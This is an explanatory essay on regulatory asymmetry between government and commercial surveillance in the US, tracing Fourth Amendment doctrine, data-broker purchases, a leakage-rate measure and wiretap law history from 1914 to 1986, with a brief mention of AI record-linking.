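# Different Rules for Government and Commercial Use of Powerful AI

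## Why governments and companies face different rules for the same technology

Regulatory asymmetry is a difference between the rules that bind a government and the rules that bind companies when both want the same capability or data. A police force and an advertising firm may each want to know where a million phones were last Tuesday. They would use the same records and most of the same software, but different bodies of law govern them, which judges and legislators developed at different times for different reasons. In the United States, the difference starts with the Constitution, which restrains government and mostly leaves private firms to ordinary legislation.

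### What the Fourth Amendment requires, and of whom

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 wiretapping case, courts have mostly asked whether officials intruded on something a person tried to keep private, and whether society would accept that expectation of privacy as reasonable. If so, the intrusion is a search, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which is written authorisation from a judge or magistrate with no stake in the investigation. The judge or magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence, and the warrant must describe specifically what the police may search.

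A subpoena, which orders someone to testify or hand over documents, is easier to get than a warrant because a prosecutor, a grand jury or an agency can usually issue one without showing probable cause. The recipient can fight it in court, but is often a bank or phone company rather than the person the records describe. Under the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s, that person generally has no Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to a business, though the Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule for phone location records.

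The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a 2019 robbery in which a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a warrant that directed Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymised data on 19 users, the officers narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google gave them those three users' names. One was Okello Chatrie. After a grand jury charged him, Chatrie invoked the exclusionary rule, under which a court generally bars the government from using evidence from an unconstitutional search at trial. The trial judge agreed that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith, which is a recognised exception. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the police had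 carried out a search, even though the data covered only two hours, and left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court. Chatrie may still stay convicted, and Justice Alito, in dissent, put his chances of getting the evidence thrown out at "virtually zero".

All of this restrains only government. Under what lawyers call the state action requirement, the Constitution applies to conduct attributable to government and generally not to private conduct. "Government" is a broad category, and the course text *Introduction to the Fourth Amendment* lists building inspectors, firefighters and public school officials among the people the amendment binds. But a landlord who goes through a tenant's drawers out of curiosity has not violated the Fourth Amendment, though the landlord may have broken other laws.

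It is harder to tell a government search from a private one when a private party works for the police. Courts usually look at whether the government knew of the private search or went along with it, whether the private party meant to help the police, and whether the government encouraged or started the search, according to Studies De Jure's *Introduction to the Fourth Amendment*. A warrant that compels Google to search its files is an easy case of government action, and Justice Gorsuch treated it as one in *Chatrie*. A company that gathers data for its own profit and later shares some of it is much harder to classify. Gray (2024), in *Is Google a State Agent*, argued that many technology companies already count as state agents because they routinely pass surveillance data to a government that has come to expect it. Gray has also argued for dropping the state action requirement altogether,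 because the amendment's framers meant to restrain private searches too. Friedman (2025) replied that Gray's history sometimes omits the broader context of the legal ideas it relies on. The requirement remains the law, and it accounts for most of the difference between American rules for government and for companies.

### Data brokers and powerful AI

A data broker is a company that collects or buys personal data and resells it. Brokers draw on public records, loyalty cards, warranty registrations, web browsing, code inside phone apps and the automated auctions that place online advertisements. In January 2022 a panel of outside advisers reported on this market to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. The panel's report, ODNI (2022), notes that one broker, LexisNexis, advertised more than 84 billion records from over 10,000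 sources. The government calls this material commercially available information. Buyers include other brokers, private firms and governments around the world. Brokers do not usually get their data from the people it describes, most of whom do not know the brokers exist.

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to summarise, translate, answer questions and follow instructions. For records, powerful AI means models that can read, link and act on them at scale. Older police and intelligence software linked records by matching a name or telephone number across databases, and analysts had to sort the material into categories beforehand. Language models can take in raw reports, transcripts and posts, and researchers have used them to match pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles, according to Just Security's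 *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. An agent, which is a model with access to other software, can then run further searches or draft a referral without a person approving each step. Many of the rules on who may hold records date from a time when reading them all was too expensive.

### The two directions

Either the government or companies can face the stricter rules. With phone location records, it is the government. Since *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, American police have needed a warrant to compel a phone company to produce a week of a customer's location history. Federal agencies have taken the position that this requirement applies when they obtain records by legal order, not when they buy them. On that view, an agency can buy comparable records from a broker without a warrant, court order or subpoena, as any private buyer can.

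Scholars disagree about whether the agencies are right. Sobel, in *End-Running Warrants*, concluded that the Fourth Amendment does not prohibit open-market purchases because they are not state action in the constitutional sense, and urged legislators to close the gap. Contributors to Lawfare, a law and national security site, argue that data the Constitution protects does not lose that protection when a broker offers it for sale. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, called the legality of these purchases an open question, and *Chatrie*, which concerned data that police had demanded rather than bought, did not settle it.

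The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that sell or use AI systems commercially, but not to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A firm that screens job applicants with AI therefore has duties under the Act that an intelligence service does not have when it ranks suspects with much the same software.

### Why bind the state harder

The argument for different rules starts with a government's power to use its records to arrest, prosecute, imprison or use force against a person. A company with the same records can send that person an advertisement, raise a price or refuse a sale, which may hurt but leaves the person free. People can also leave a company for a competitor, but they would have to move to come under a different police force.

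American history gives some support to this worry. During the Vietnam War, the Army ran a domestic programme called CONUS Intel, which had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Its targets included civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups, according to Just Security. The ODNI panel raised a similar concern about data that agencies buy. It observed that no government would have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones and web tracking have had that effect without government involvement. An agency that buys the resulting data gains a power that no legislature chose to give it. One of the panel's examples was a list of everyone who attended a protest.

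Intelligence officials reasonably object that foreign governments can buy the same records, so a rule that binds only American agencies leaves those agencies knowing less about Americans than their adversaries do. The panel accepted part of this and wrote that the agencies "cannot willingly blind" themselves to the data. The objection is strongest for foreign threats and much weaker for ordinary policing, because a foreign service that learns an American's location cannot charge him with a crime.

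### Why bind companies harder

Companies collect data first, and from nearly everyone. The police in *Chatrie* received data on 19 people, while more than 500 million had switched on Location History, the Google service that logged their phones' positions about every two minutes. A rule that limits what companies collect also limits everyone who might later obtain the data, including the state, which cannot demand or buy what nobody has gathered. A decade of warrants and litigation had left police able to get location data from Google, but Google says it can no longer answer warrants of the kind that caught Chatrie because in July 2025 it moved Location History off its own servers and onto users' devices.

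Companies also answer to shareholders rather than voters, while officials face elections, legislative hearings and public-records requests, at least in principle. Private misuse can do damage without any state action for a court to restrain. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* describes how anti-abortion groups used bought location data to target people who had visited Planned Parenthood clinics. The Fourth Amendment did not protect those visitors, so protecting them falls to legislators, who regulate data firms on the same basis as doctors or food. Defenders of a national security exemption usually cite the state's duty to protect as well, arguing that a government needs latitude that a company does not because it must guard the country.

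Each argument depends on a check that may be missing. Customers can restrain a phone company a little by leaving, but hardly at all when Android warns them that their devices will not "work correctly" without Location History. They cannot restrain a data broker this way, because they were never its customers. Elections restrain an agency only if voters can find out what it does. When an agency secretly buys data from a broker, neither check works, which is one reason the purchases attract criticism from people who otherwise disagree about whom to regulate.

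### What happens at the boundary

Different rules for governments and companies lead to workaround purchasing, in which an agency buys data or a service that it could not lawfully collect, demand or build itself without meeting a stricter rule. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch recounts how Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compared this to police without a warrant paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a tenant's spare key. The comparison is inexact because a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home, while a broker can often point to terms that the user accepted, and defenders of the purchases rely on the seller's consent. Agencies do not always have to pay, and Slobogin (2023), in *"Volunteer" Searches*, noted that police can get much of what once took a search or a subpoena "simply by asking or paying" a company.

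Capability leakage happens when someone keeps, rebuilds, sells or steals a capability that the law restricts in one place, and it then appears where the restriction does not apply. For example, if a city bans its police from using face recognition, a private firm with the same software and a large photograph collection can still sell searches to the next county. Leakage can also start inside government. A tool that companies are banned from selling might survive in an exempt intelligence agency and later be stolen.

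Third, accountability is lost when an agency buys data instead of getting a warrant, usually with little notice. A warrant leaves a record of the application and the magistrate's decision, and if charges follow, the defendant has a reason to challenge both. The company holding the data can also act as a check. In *Chatrie*, Justice Jackson pointed out that the officers first sought further data on all 19 devices and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. An agency that buys a bulk dataset doesn't need a magistrate's approval, and the supplier has little reason to refuse the sale.

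### The leakage rate

How much a stricter rule achieves depends on how much activity it stops and how much it merely moves. Climate economists have a measure for this. When one group of countries cuts its carbon emissions, some production shifts to countries with looser rules, and IPCC (2007), an assessment by the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the acting countries divided by the fall inside them. The same ratio carries over to surveillance:

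leakage rate = growth in the unrestricted route ÷ fall in the restricted route

In a hypothetical country, police make 1,000 warrant requests a year for location data. A court tightens the rule, and requests fall to 600. Over the same period, police purchases of location data from brokers rise by 300. The leakage rate, the share of the drop in requests that is offset by purchases, is 300/400, or 75%, and total acquisitions fall by only 100. If purchases had risen by 500, the rate would be 125%, and police would have acquired location data more often than before. The rate can also be negative if agencies take the rule as a signal to buy less as well.

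Leakage is hard to estimate even in climate policy, where the measure comes from. One model of the Kyoto Protocol that the IPCC reviewed put it at 10.5%, with a range of 5% to 15%; another, with different assumptions about competition in heavy industry, gave 25% to 130%. More than a decade later, Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, still described the rate as subject to "significant uncertainty". Warrants and purchases are harder to compare because, unlike emissions, they have no common unit. If, again with invented figures, each of the 400 lost warrants would have covered 20 people, or 8,000 in all, and a single new broker contract covers a million, the leakage rate counted in people is 12,500%.

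It is also hard to tell how much of a change the rule caused. If broker data was getting cheaper and purchases would have grown by 200 anyway, the rule caused only 100 of the 300 in the worked example, and the rate drops to 25%. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* makes the same point about factories, which move for many reasons unrelated to climate policy. Warrant counts also change for other reasons. Google received its first geofence warrant, the kind used in *Chatrie*, in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Any collapse in that number since June 2026 would be weak evidence of the Supreme Court ruling's effect, because Google had already moved the data out of reach a year earlier.

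Those warrants were at least counted, but the record of data purchases has bigger gaps. *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (2021), a report from Laperruque's organisation, found multiple agencies spending tens of millions of dollars or more on multi-year contracts. It also found that agencies often describe the data they want as "open source" or "publicly available", which makes the contracts hard to search for. The government has trouble tracking its own data too. When intelligence officials asked the agencies in early 2021 what commercial data they held, the answers were neither comprehensive nor reliable, according to the ODNI panel. Some contracts are for services that require data but don't mention it, and some agencies receive data that another agency bought. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it received smartphone location data which another agency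 had bought with DIA funding, so a search of the DIA's own data contracts might well have missed it.

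## Wiretaps and privately gathered evidence, 1914 to 1967

The exclusionary rule that Okello Chatrie invoked comes from a lottery case. In December 1911 police in Kansas City, Missouri, arrested Fremont Weeks at the railway station where he worked for an express company. Other officers entered his room with a key that a neighbour had told them how to find, and took papers, which they gave to a federal marshal. Later that day the marshal returned with police to look for more and took letters from a chest of drawers. Nobody had a search warrant. Prosecutors used both sets of papers to convict Weeks of sending lottery tickets through the post.

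In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the trial court should have returned the letters that the marshal had taken. If prosecutors could keep such papers, the Court reasoned, the Fourth Amendment "might as well be stricken from the Constitution". The Court treated the papers taken by city police differently because the police had not acted under federal authority, and the amendment's limits "reach the Federal Government and its agencies". Federal prosecutors could therefore use papers from only one of two searches made of the same room on the same day. The rule did not cover local police or private persons.

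### Stolen papers

J. C. McDowell ran the natural gas division of the Cities Service Company, an oil and gas holding company, until its managers dismissed him for alleged fraud. In March 1920 a company representative took over McDowell's Pittsburgh office and put detectives in charge. While the detectives were there, someone blew open two safes and forced open the desk, and the company shipped the papers to its Wall Street offices. In June the managers contacted the Justice Department and handed over a letter from the desk. McDowell asked a federal judge to order his papers returned, and the judge agreed that the government should not use stolen property.

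The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). No federal official had taken part in the seizure or known of it until months later, so the government had not violated the Fourth Amendment, and McDowell could seek redress from whoever took the papers. His lawyers had warned that such a ruling would let private complainants strip people of their constitutional rights through "the mere acquiescence of the Government". Justice Brandeis, joined by Justice Holmes, dissented.

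*Burdeau* is weak evidence that anyone moved a search into private hands, because the company had its own reasons to look for proof against a former executive. But the ruling meant that the government lost nothing by using a private search if officials learned of it afterwards, and it gave them little reason to ask how a helpful company had got its documents. Courts still rely on the case. Syfert's *Burdeau v. McDowell*, an online index of later citations, lists a federal court in Minnesota that discussed it in 2021. One opinion in a 1964 New York case, however, had concluded that the Supreme Court had in effect overruled it. The argument for warrantless data purchases rests on the same distinction between private and government searches.

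### The silver platter

Local police were a bigger gap in the exclusionary rule than private companies, because searching was part of their job. For decades federal prosecutors could use evidence that state officers had seized unlawfully, as long as federal agents had no part in the search. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote in 1926, "The nation may keep what the servants of the States supply." Lawyers later called the practice the silver platter doctrine, after a phrase in a 1949 Supreme Court opinion.

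Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, made the doctrine harder to apply because federal agents and state police were pursuing the same bootleggers. In *Byars v. United States* (1927), a federal agent had joined a local search, and the Supreme Court excluded the evidence. In *Gambino v. United States*, later the same year, state troopers had searched a car and seized liquor with no federal officer present. Nothing suggested that the defendants had broken a state law, so the justices concluded that the troopers had acted solely for the United States and excluded that evidence too. Lower courts then had to decide case by case how much federal involvement was too much, and they often disagreed.

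The doctrine lost its legal basis in 1949, when the Supreme Court held in *Wolf v. Colorado* that the Constitution also forbids unreasonable searches by state officers. Most federal courts kept admitting the evidence until *Elkins et al. v. United States* (1960). The defendants in *Elkins* were accused of wiretapping. Officers in Oregon had searched a home for obscene films and found none, but seized recordings and a recording machine. Two state courts held the search unlawful. Meanwhile, federal agents with a federal warrant collected the equipment from the bank where state officials had stored it. After the state case collapsed, federal prosecutors used the equipment to win convictions.

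Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, objected that the doctrine "implicitly invites federal officers to withdraw" from joint work and tacitly encourages state officers to ignore the Constitution. His argument was about incentives, and he conceded that no statistics could show whether people suffered fewer lawless searches in states that excluded illegally seized evidence. By then 26 states excluded at least some of it and 24 still admitted it. The clearest evidence that searches shifted from federal to state officers is *Gambino*, in which state troopers did the work of federal Prohibition agents. Nobody counted how often that happened, so the rate can't be estimated. *Elkins* ended the doctrine, and a year later *Mapp v. Ohio* required state courts to exclude illegally seized evidence too. Both decisions left in place the exception for private searches from *Burdeau*.

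### Listening without entering

Telephone taps raised a different problem because an agent could listen to a household without entering the house. Roy Olmstead ran a Seattle liquor-smuggling business with at least fifty workers, two seagoing ships and sales of more than $2 million a year. Federal Prohibition agents tapped eight telephones over nearly five months, attaching wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the suspects' homes. Their notes filled 775 typed pages.

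In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held five to four that the wiretapping was not a search or seizure, because the agents had only listened, without entering a home or office or taking anything tangible. Chief Justice Taft added that Congress could make intercepted calls inadmissible.

The agents had broken a Washington State law that made wiretapping a crime for everyone, but the prosecution could still use the results. In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, Brandeis wrote that officials should obey "the same rules of conduct that are commands to the citizen". He also argued that the Fourth Amendment had to cover new methods of intrusion, and predicted that the government might one day reproduce private papers in court without removing them from a drawer. He distinguished *Burdeau*, despite having dissented in it, because a private detective had taken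 McDowell's papers without federal knowledge, while the government had paid for the taps on Olmstead. Telephone companies were also unhappy with the tapping, and in *Motion of counsel for The Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Rupp, Bracelen and Strahan asked the Court for permission to file a brief on behalf of several of them, including AT&T.

Some officials were stricter than the Court. Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had banned wiretapping by the Justice Department in 1924, and the manual of its Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, listed it under "unethical tactics". But Prohibition agents worked for the Treasury, where the ban did not apply. After their bureau moved to the Justice Department in 1930, Attorney General William Mitchell wrote that the department could not have one bureau that tapped and another that did not. In 1931 he relaxed the stricter rule and let both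 bureaus tap for limited purposes with senior approval, according to the *Final Report* (1976) of the Church Committee, which investigated intelligence abuses for the Senate.

### Section 605 and the word "and"

Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 provided that no person could, without the sender's permission, "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents. As written, it applied equally to federal agents, city detectives and private individuals.

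The government argued that section 605 did not cover federal officers. This argument was tested in the case of Frank Nardone and three others tried for smuggling alcohol. An investigator had presented excerpts from 72 tapped conversations at the trial, according to Time's *Boards & Bureaus*. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that section 605 did cover federal agents and that prosecutors could not use the conversations. In the second *Nardone v. United States* (1939), the justices also barred evidence that agents had found by following up what they heard, but the accused first had to prove that agents had tapped the line. On the same day, in *Weiss v. United States* (1939), the Court extended the statute to calls within a single state.

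A federal wiretap was now almost useless at trial, but Justice Department lawyers maintained that it was still legal. In their reading, a person violated section 605 only by both intercepting a message and divulging it. They argued that an agent who told his superior what he had heard had not divulged it, because the information had not left the government, and that the *Nardone* rulings were about revealing conversations in court. On this view, agents could go on tapping as long as they kept the contents within the federal government.

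Robert Jackson, who became Attorney General in 1940, banned all FBI wiretapping that March. President Roosevelt overrode him in a memorandum of 21 May. Roosevelt agreed that tapping in ordinary cases was "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights", but did not believe the justices had meant their ruling to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He authorised Jackson to approve listening devices against suspected spies and subversives, and asked him to keep their use to a minimum and limit it to aliens as far as possible. Roosevelt had created an early national security exemption by interpreting a court decision.

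In March 1941 Jackson defended the narrow reading of section 605 in a letter to a congressman, writing that "Any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires" and act on what he heard, if he did not divulge it. Since section 605 drew no distinction between officials and private citizens, he could not permit FBI wiretaps without also permitting private ones. He was more cautious about trials, and in *Wiretapping by Members of the Naval Intelligence Service* he advised the Navy against recording calls on its own lines for use in prosecutions. His successor, Francis Biddle, told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, that he would keep to the department's reading until the courts decided otherwise.

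### Out of sight

The *Nardone* rule penalized wiretapping only at trial, so agents had reason to keep their taps from coming up there. Agents gathering intelligence did not need a trial, and even those seeking a conviction could still use taps to find leads. A defendant had to prove a tap existed before a court would consider whether evidence had been derived from it, and usually had no way of finding out about it. No judge had to approve a tap beforehand, so the main check was the requirement of approval by the Attorney General, which the Church Committee found officials had often ignored.

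The permission also grew in 1946, when Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew Roosevelt's directive. Clark quoted the paragraph that authorised surveillance but left out its last sentence, in which Roosevelt had asked officials to keep taps to a minimum and preferably limit them to aliens. Clark also proposed adding cases "vitally affecting the domestic security, or where human life is in jeopardy". Truman agreed. The U.S. Senate later printed the two documents together in a hearing record, where the omission is easy to see. Hidden microphones had even less oversight. Section 605 did not apply to conversations in a room, and until 1965 the FBI did not need the Attorney General's approval to install each microphone.

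In *Prepared Statement of Hon. Edward H. Levi* (1975), Attorney General Levi told senators that the FBI had installed 6 telephone taps in 1940, 67 in 1941, 304 in 1942, 519 in 1945 and 115 in 1960. These totals count reinstalled taps again and exclude taps by other agencies. They show that agents made hundreds of taps a year that they could not use in court. They don't establish that the *Nardone* rulings pushed agents towards secret collection, because the Second World War presumably accounts for much of the increase.

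In *Benanti v. United States* (1957), New York police had tapped a telephone under state law in search of narcotics and found untaxed alcohol instead, which they passed to federal authorities. *Criminal Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, explains that the Supreme Court excluded the evidence because the tap violated section 605. For the next three years, federal courts had to exclude evidence that state police obtained by violating a federal statute, though most still admitted evidence obtained in violation of the Constitution. Stewart pointed to this contradiction in *Elkins*. Prosecutors could use wiretap evidence in state courts until *Lee v. Florida* in 1968.

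### *The Eavesdroppers*

Most of what the public knew about private and local police wiretapping came from one book, the result of a national study in the 1950s. The Pennsylvania Bar Association Endowment paid for the study to help state legislators write rules for both police and private citizens. It chose Samuel Dash, a former Philadelphia district attorney and later chief counsel to the Senate Watergate Committee, to carry it out. Dash interviewed police officers, private detectives and telephone company staff in several cities, often in confidence. Richard Schwartz, an electrical engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the equipment, and Robert Knowlton, a law professor, surveyed the law.

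Their 483-page report, *The Eavesdroppers* (1959), described extensive wiretapping by state and local police, including in states that prohibited it. Dash reported that plainclothes police tapped without a court order even in New York, where officers could ask a judge for one. Private detectives also sold taps to clients in divorce cases and business disputes. Dash and his co-authors found much more than the foundation expected, according to Spybusters (2018), a security blog. Private tapping was an established enough trade that contributors to a Minnesota Law Review (1960) symposium on wiretapping included a private investigator as well as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

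The book is much better evidence that a practice existed than of how common it was. Dash did not draw a random sample of cities or officers, and readers could not check what unnamed sources had told him. A detective might exaggerate to impress him, and a police chief had reason to deny everything. The book also could not show how much of the private tapping resulted from the Justice Department's reading of section 605, since some detectives would have tapped whatever the law was. It was still influential because nobody had better figures. Schwartz testified in May 1958, before publication, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Wiretapping, Eavesdropping, and the Bill of Rights* (1958), and legislators kept putting parts of the book into hearing records for a decade.

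### Berger and Katz

The Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead* in two steps in 1967. In June, in *Berger v. New York*, it struck down a state law that let judges authorise eavesdropping without requiring police to specify the conversations they were after or to tell the target afterwards. The law also let police listen for two months on a single showing of cause. Justice Tom Clark wrote the opinion, two decades after he had asked Truman to widen Roosevelt's directive.

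*Katz v. United States* followed in December. FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth from which Charles Katz phoned in bets. Because they had not entered the booth, the recording would not have counted as a search under *Olmstead*. The majority held that it was a search and that the agents should have gone to a judge first, even though they had taken care to record only Katz. Black dissented, objecting that the amendment's framers had been concerned with officials who broke into homes and took belongings, and that the Court had never before counted eavesdropping as a search.

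The *Katz* majority expressly left open whether the president needed a warrant in national security cases, the category Roosevelt had carved out in 1940. The decision also did not restrain private eavesdroppers. The federal wiretap statute of 1968 dealt with both them and the FBI.

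## Wiretap statutes and the third-party doctrine, 1968 to 1986

In June 1968, six months after *Katz*, Congress passed a new wiretap law as Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. The Justice Department had read section 605 to let agents tap telephones as long as they kept what they heard inside the government. Title III ended that by making interception itself a crime, and it made disclosing or using an illegally intercepted call a separate crime. The ban, now in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), carries up to five years in prison and applies to "any person", which the statute defines to include government employees.

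The 1968 Wiretap Act comes closer than any other American surveillance law to one rule for government and private parties, but its exceptions treat the two somewhat differently. A phone company's staff may overhear calls when their work requires it or to protect the company's property, though the company may not monitor calls at random except for quality checks. Anyone may record a conversation if one party to it agrees, so police can send in an informant with a hidden recorder and a private person can tape her own calls. Private people lose this exception if they record in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, a condition Congress did not attach to officials.

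Only the government can use the exception for court orders. A prosecutor must show a judge probable cause that someone is committing one of a list of serious crimes, and explain why ordinary investigation has failed or probably would. The judge can authorize up to 30 days of listening and grant extensions. Agents must try to avoid irrelevant calls, and the judge must normally ensure that the target is notified within 90 days after the tap ends. These conditions met most of the objections in *Berger*. Private detectives cannot apply for an order, so those whom Samuel Dash found selling taps to divorcing spouses could no longer do so lawfully unless someone on the line agreed.

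Congress also restricted interception equipment. The same chapter of the U.S. Code, *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2011), makes it a crime to manufacture, sell, advertise or possess devices designed mainly for secret interception. Phone companies, government agencies and their contractors are exempt, so a lawful trade in these devices continued, with the state as its main customer.

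### What the wiretap reports show

Title III requires judges and prosecutors to report every wiretap order. Under the U.S. Code, prosecutors must include the number of people overheard, the cost, the arrests and convictions that followed, and how often defendants asked a court to exclude the evidence. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2002* counted 1,358 completed taps, and its *Wiretap Report 2005* counted 1,773. Judges turned down one application in 2005. According to the *Wiretap Report 2025*, courts authorised 4,148 taps in 2015 and 1,735 in 2025, a 58% drop. About half of the 2025 taps were mainly for drug cases, and the average tap cost $92,963.

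Title III's clearest achievement is the public record of wiretaps. Before 1968, anyone who wanted to know how much the police tapped had to rely on Dash's unnamed sources. The record is still incomplete, as prosecutors had sent no data on 329 of the 2025 orders. It also covers only taps that judges approved under the criminal law, which excludes illegal taps, recordings by consent and foreign intelligence surveillance. The reports therefore cannot show how far private tapping or unlawful police tapping declined.

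The fall in wiretaps since 2015 also does not prove that police collect less. Part of the latest drop occurred because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024. Encryption has also made many taps less useful. In 2025 officers encountered it in 525 taps and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Police also gained other ways to collect data, such as geofence warrants. It looks as if the strict wiretap rules pushed police toward methods with looser rules, but smartphones would have given police more records to request even if wiretap law had never changed.

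### Project SHAMROCK and FISA

Title III mostly exempted national security surveillance, stating that nothing in it limited the president's constitutional power to protect the country. In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for domestic security wiretaps but did not decide whether they were also required for surveillance of foreign powers. By then one of the largest interception programmes had been running for 27 years without any judge's involvement.

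In August 1945 Army signals officers asked the main companies that carried international telegrams, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to supply copies of the telegrams after wartime censorship ended. The companies' lawyers worried that this might violate section 605. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured executives that they would not be prosecuted, though he could not bind his successors. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the arrangement, known as Project SHAMROCK, in 1952. Some of the companies later supplied magnetic tapes, which let the agency search for names by computer. The Church Committee found that NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month by the programme's last years. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the programme in May 1975, while the committee was investigating.

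Agencies did not need to buy anything, because the companies cooperated out of patriotism and relied on private promises. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Congress addressed both the agencies and the companies. For the agencies, it created a special court that meets in secret and must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent before approving surveillance. The Act also repealed Title III's disclaimer about presidential power and made FISA and Title III the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. Intercepting foreign communications by methods outside FISA's definition of electronic surveillance remained exempt, so the NSA could still do much of its work abroad.

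A carrier may now help with a tap only if it has a court order or a written certification from the Attorney General or another authorised official. The certification must state that the law requires no warrant and that the request meets every statutory requirement, and it must specify what help the government wants and for how long. A company that complies is immune from lawsuits. An assurance like Forrestal's would no longer protect a company, but certification still does not involve a judge, and its value depends on the honesty of the official who signs.

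### Bank records and dialled numbers

These statutes protected what people said, but the Supreme Court gave much less protection to the records that businesses kept about them. In January 1973 firefighters at a warehouse in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Two weeks later federal agents took grand jury subpoenas to the two banks used by Mitch Miller, who had rented the building. A court clerk had issued the subpoenas blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. The banks copied Miller's cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him, and prosecutors used the cheques at trial to help prove a conspiracy.

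In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that a depositor had no Fourth Amendment interest in his banks' records of his accounts. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to copy their customers' cheques. An appeals court had thrown out the evidence against Miller because it thought the government had got round the Fourth Amendment by ordering the copies and then collecting them with defective subpoenas. Justice Powell reasoned that the papers were the banks' own business records. He also found that Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in their contents, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, where employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. A depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass his information to the government, even if he shared it for a limited purpose. Powell thought it made no difference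 that Congress had required the copies. He called the banks' failure to tell Miller about the subpoenas "unattractive" but held that it had no legal consequences.

Powell noted that the agents had used narrow subpoenas and had not inquired broadly into anyone's private life. He also distinguished a California case in which a bank gave police a customer's statements simply because they asked. But he had refused to make Miller's rights depend on whether the subpoenas were valid, and Justice Brennan, in dissent, pointed out the tension. If a depositor has no protected interest in the records, he has no Fourth Amendment ground to complain when the bank hands them over without a subpoena or sells them.

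Brennan adopted the reasoning of the California judges, who had written that opening a bank account is "not entirely volitional" because nobody can take part in economic life without one, and that bank records together amount to "a virtual current biography". Justice Marshall was angrier. Two years earlier, over his objection, the Court had upheld the Bank Secrecy Act and treated depositors' complaints as premature, and now the majority found Miller's complaint too late.

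The telephone case began with a robbery in Baltimore in March 1976. The victim, Patricia McDonough, started getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber, and during one of them she saw his car pass her house. Police spotted a matching car nearby and traced it to Michael Lee Smith. At their request and without a warrant, the phone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a line but not the conversation. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's.

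In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), five justices held that this was not a search. Justice Blackmun wrote that callers know they are giving the numbers they dial to the phone company, and that the company can record them, since long-distance calls appear on their bills. He added that the switching equipment had only replaced the operator, who used to take the number by voice. Smith's lawyers argued that the company did not usually record local calls. Blackmun replied that Fourth Amendment protection should not vary with a private company's billing practices.

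Justice Stewart objected that *Katz* had protected conversations, which also pass through the company's equipment. He thought a list of numbers could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". Justice Marshall rejected the idea that callers accept a risk, since people who need a telephone have no real choice. He also warned that if protection depended only on what people expected, the government could narrow the Fourth Amendment by announcing that it would read some of the mail.

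In a footnote in *Smith*, the Court assumed that the phone company's conduct was state action because the company had installed the device at the request of the police. The Court ruled against Smith only because he had no privacy interest in the numbers. By that logic, a company that collects data at an agency's request may well be acting for the state, which matters when agencies buy data.

### Partial repairs

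Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (Kerr, 2008) explains that the Act lets customers ask a court to block a subpoena for their bank records. Miller never had that option, but the Act applies only to federal agencies and largely exempts grand jury subpoenas, the kind that agents used against him.

A 1986 law requires police to get a court order before using a pen register, but an official need only certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation. Unlike with a warrant, the judge does not weigh the evidence. Kerr regards the lower standard as a strength because police can use pen registers early in a case, before they have probable cause, while the paperwork discourages officers from harassing people.

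### The Stored Communications Act, clause by clause

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, mainly to protect email and other messages that companies hold for their customers. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. Section 2701 makes it a crime to access stored messages without authorisation, but exempts the company that runs the service. Section 2702 governs what that company may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 governs what the government may force it to disclose.

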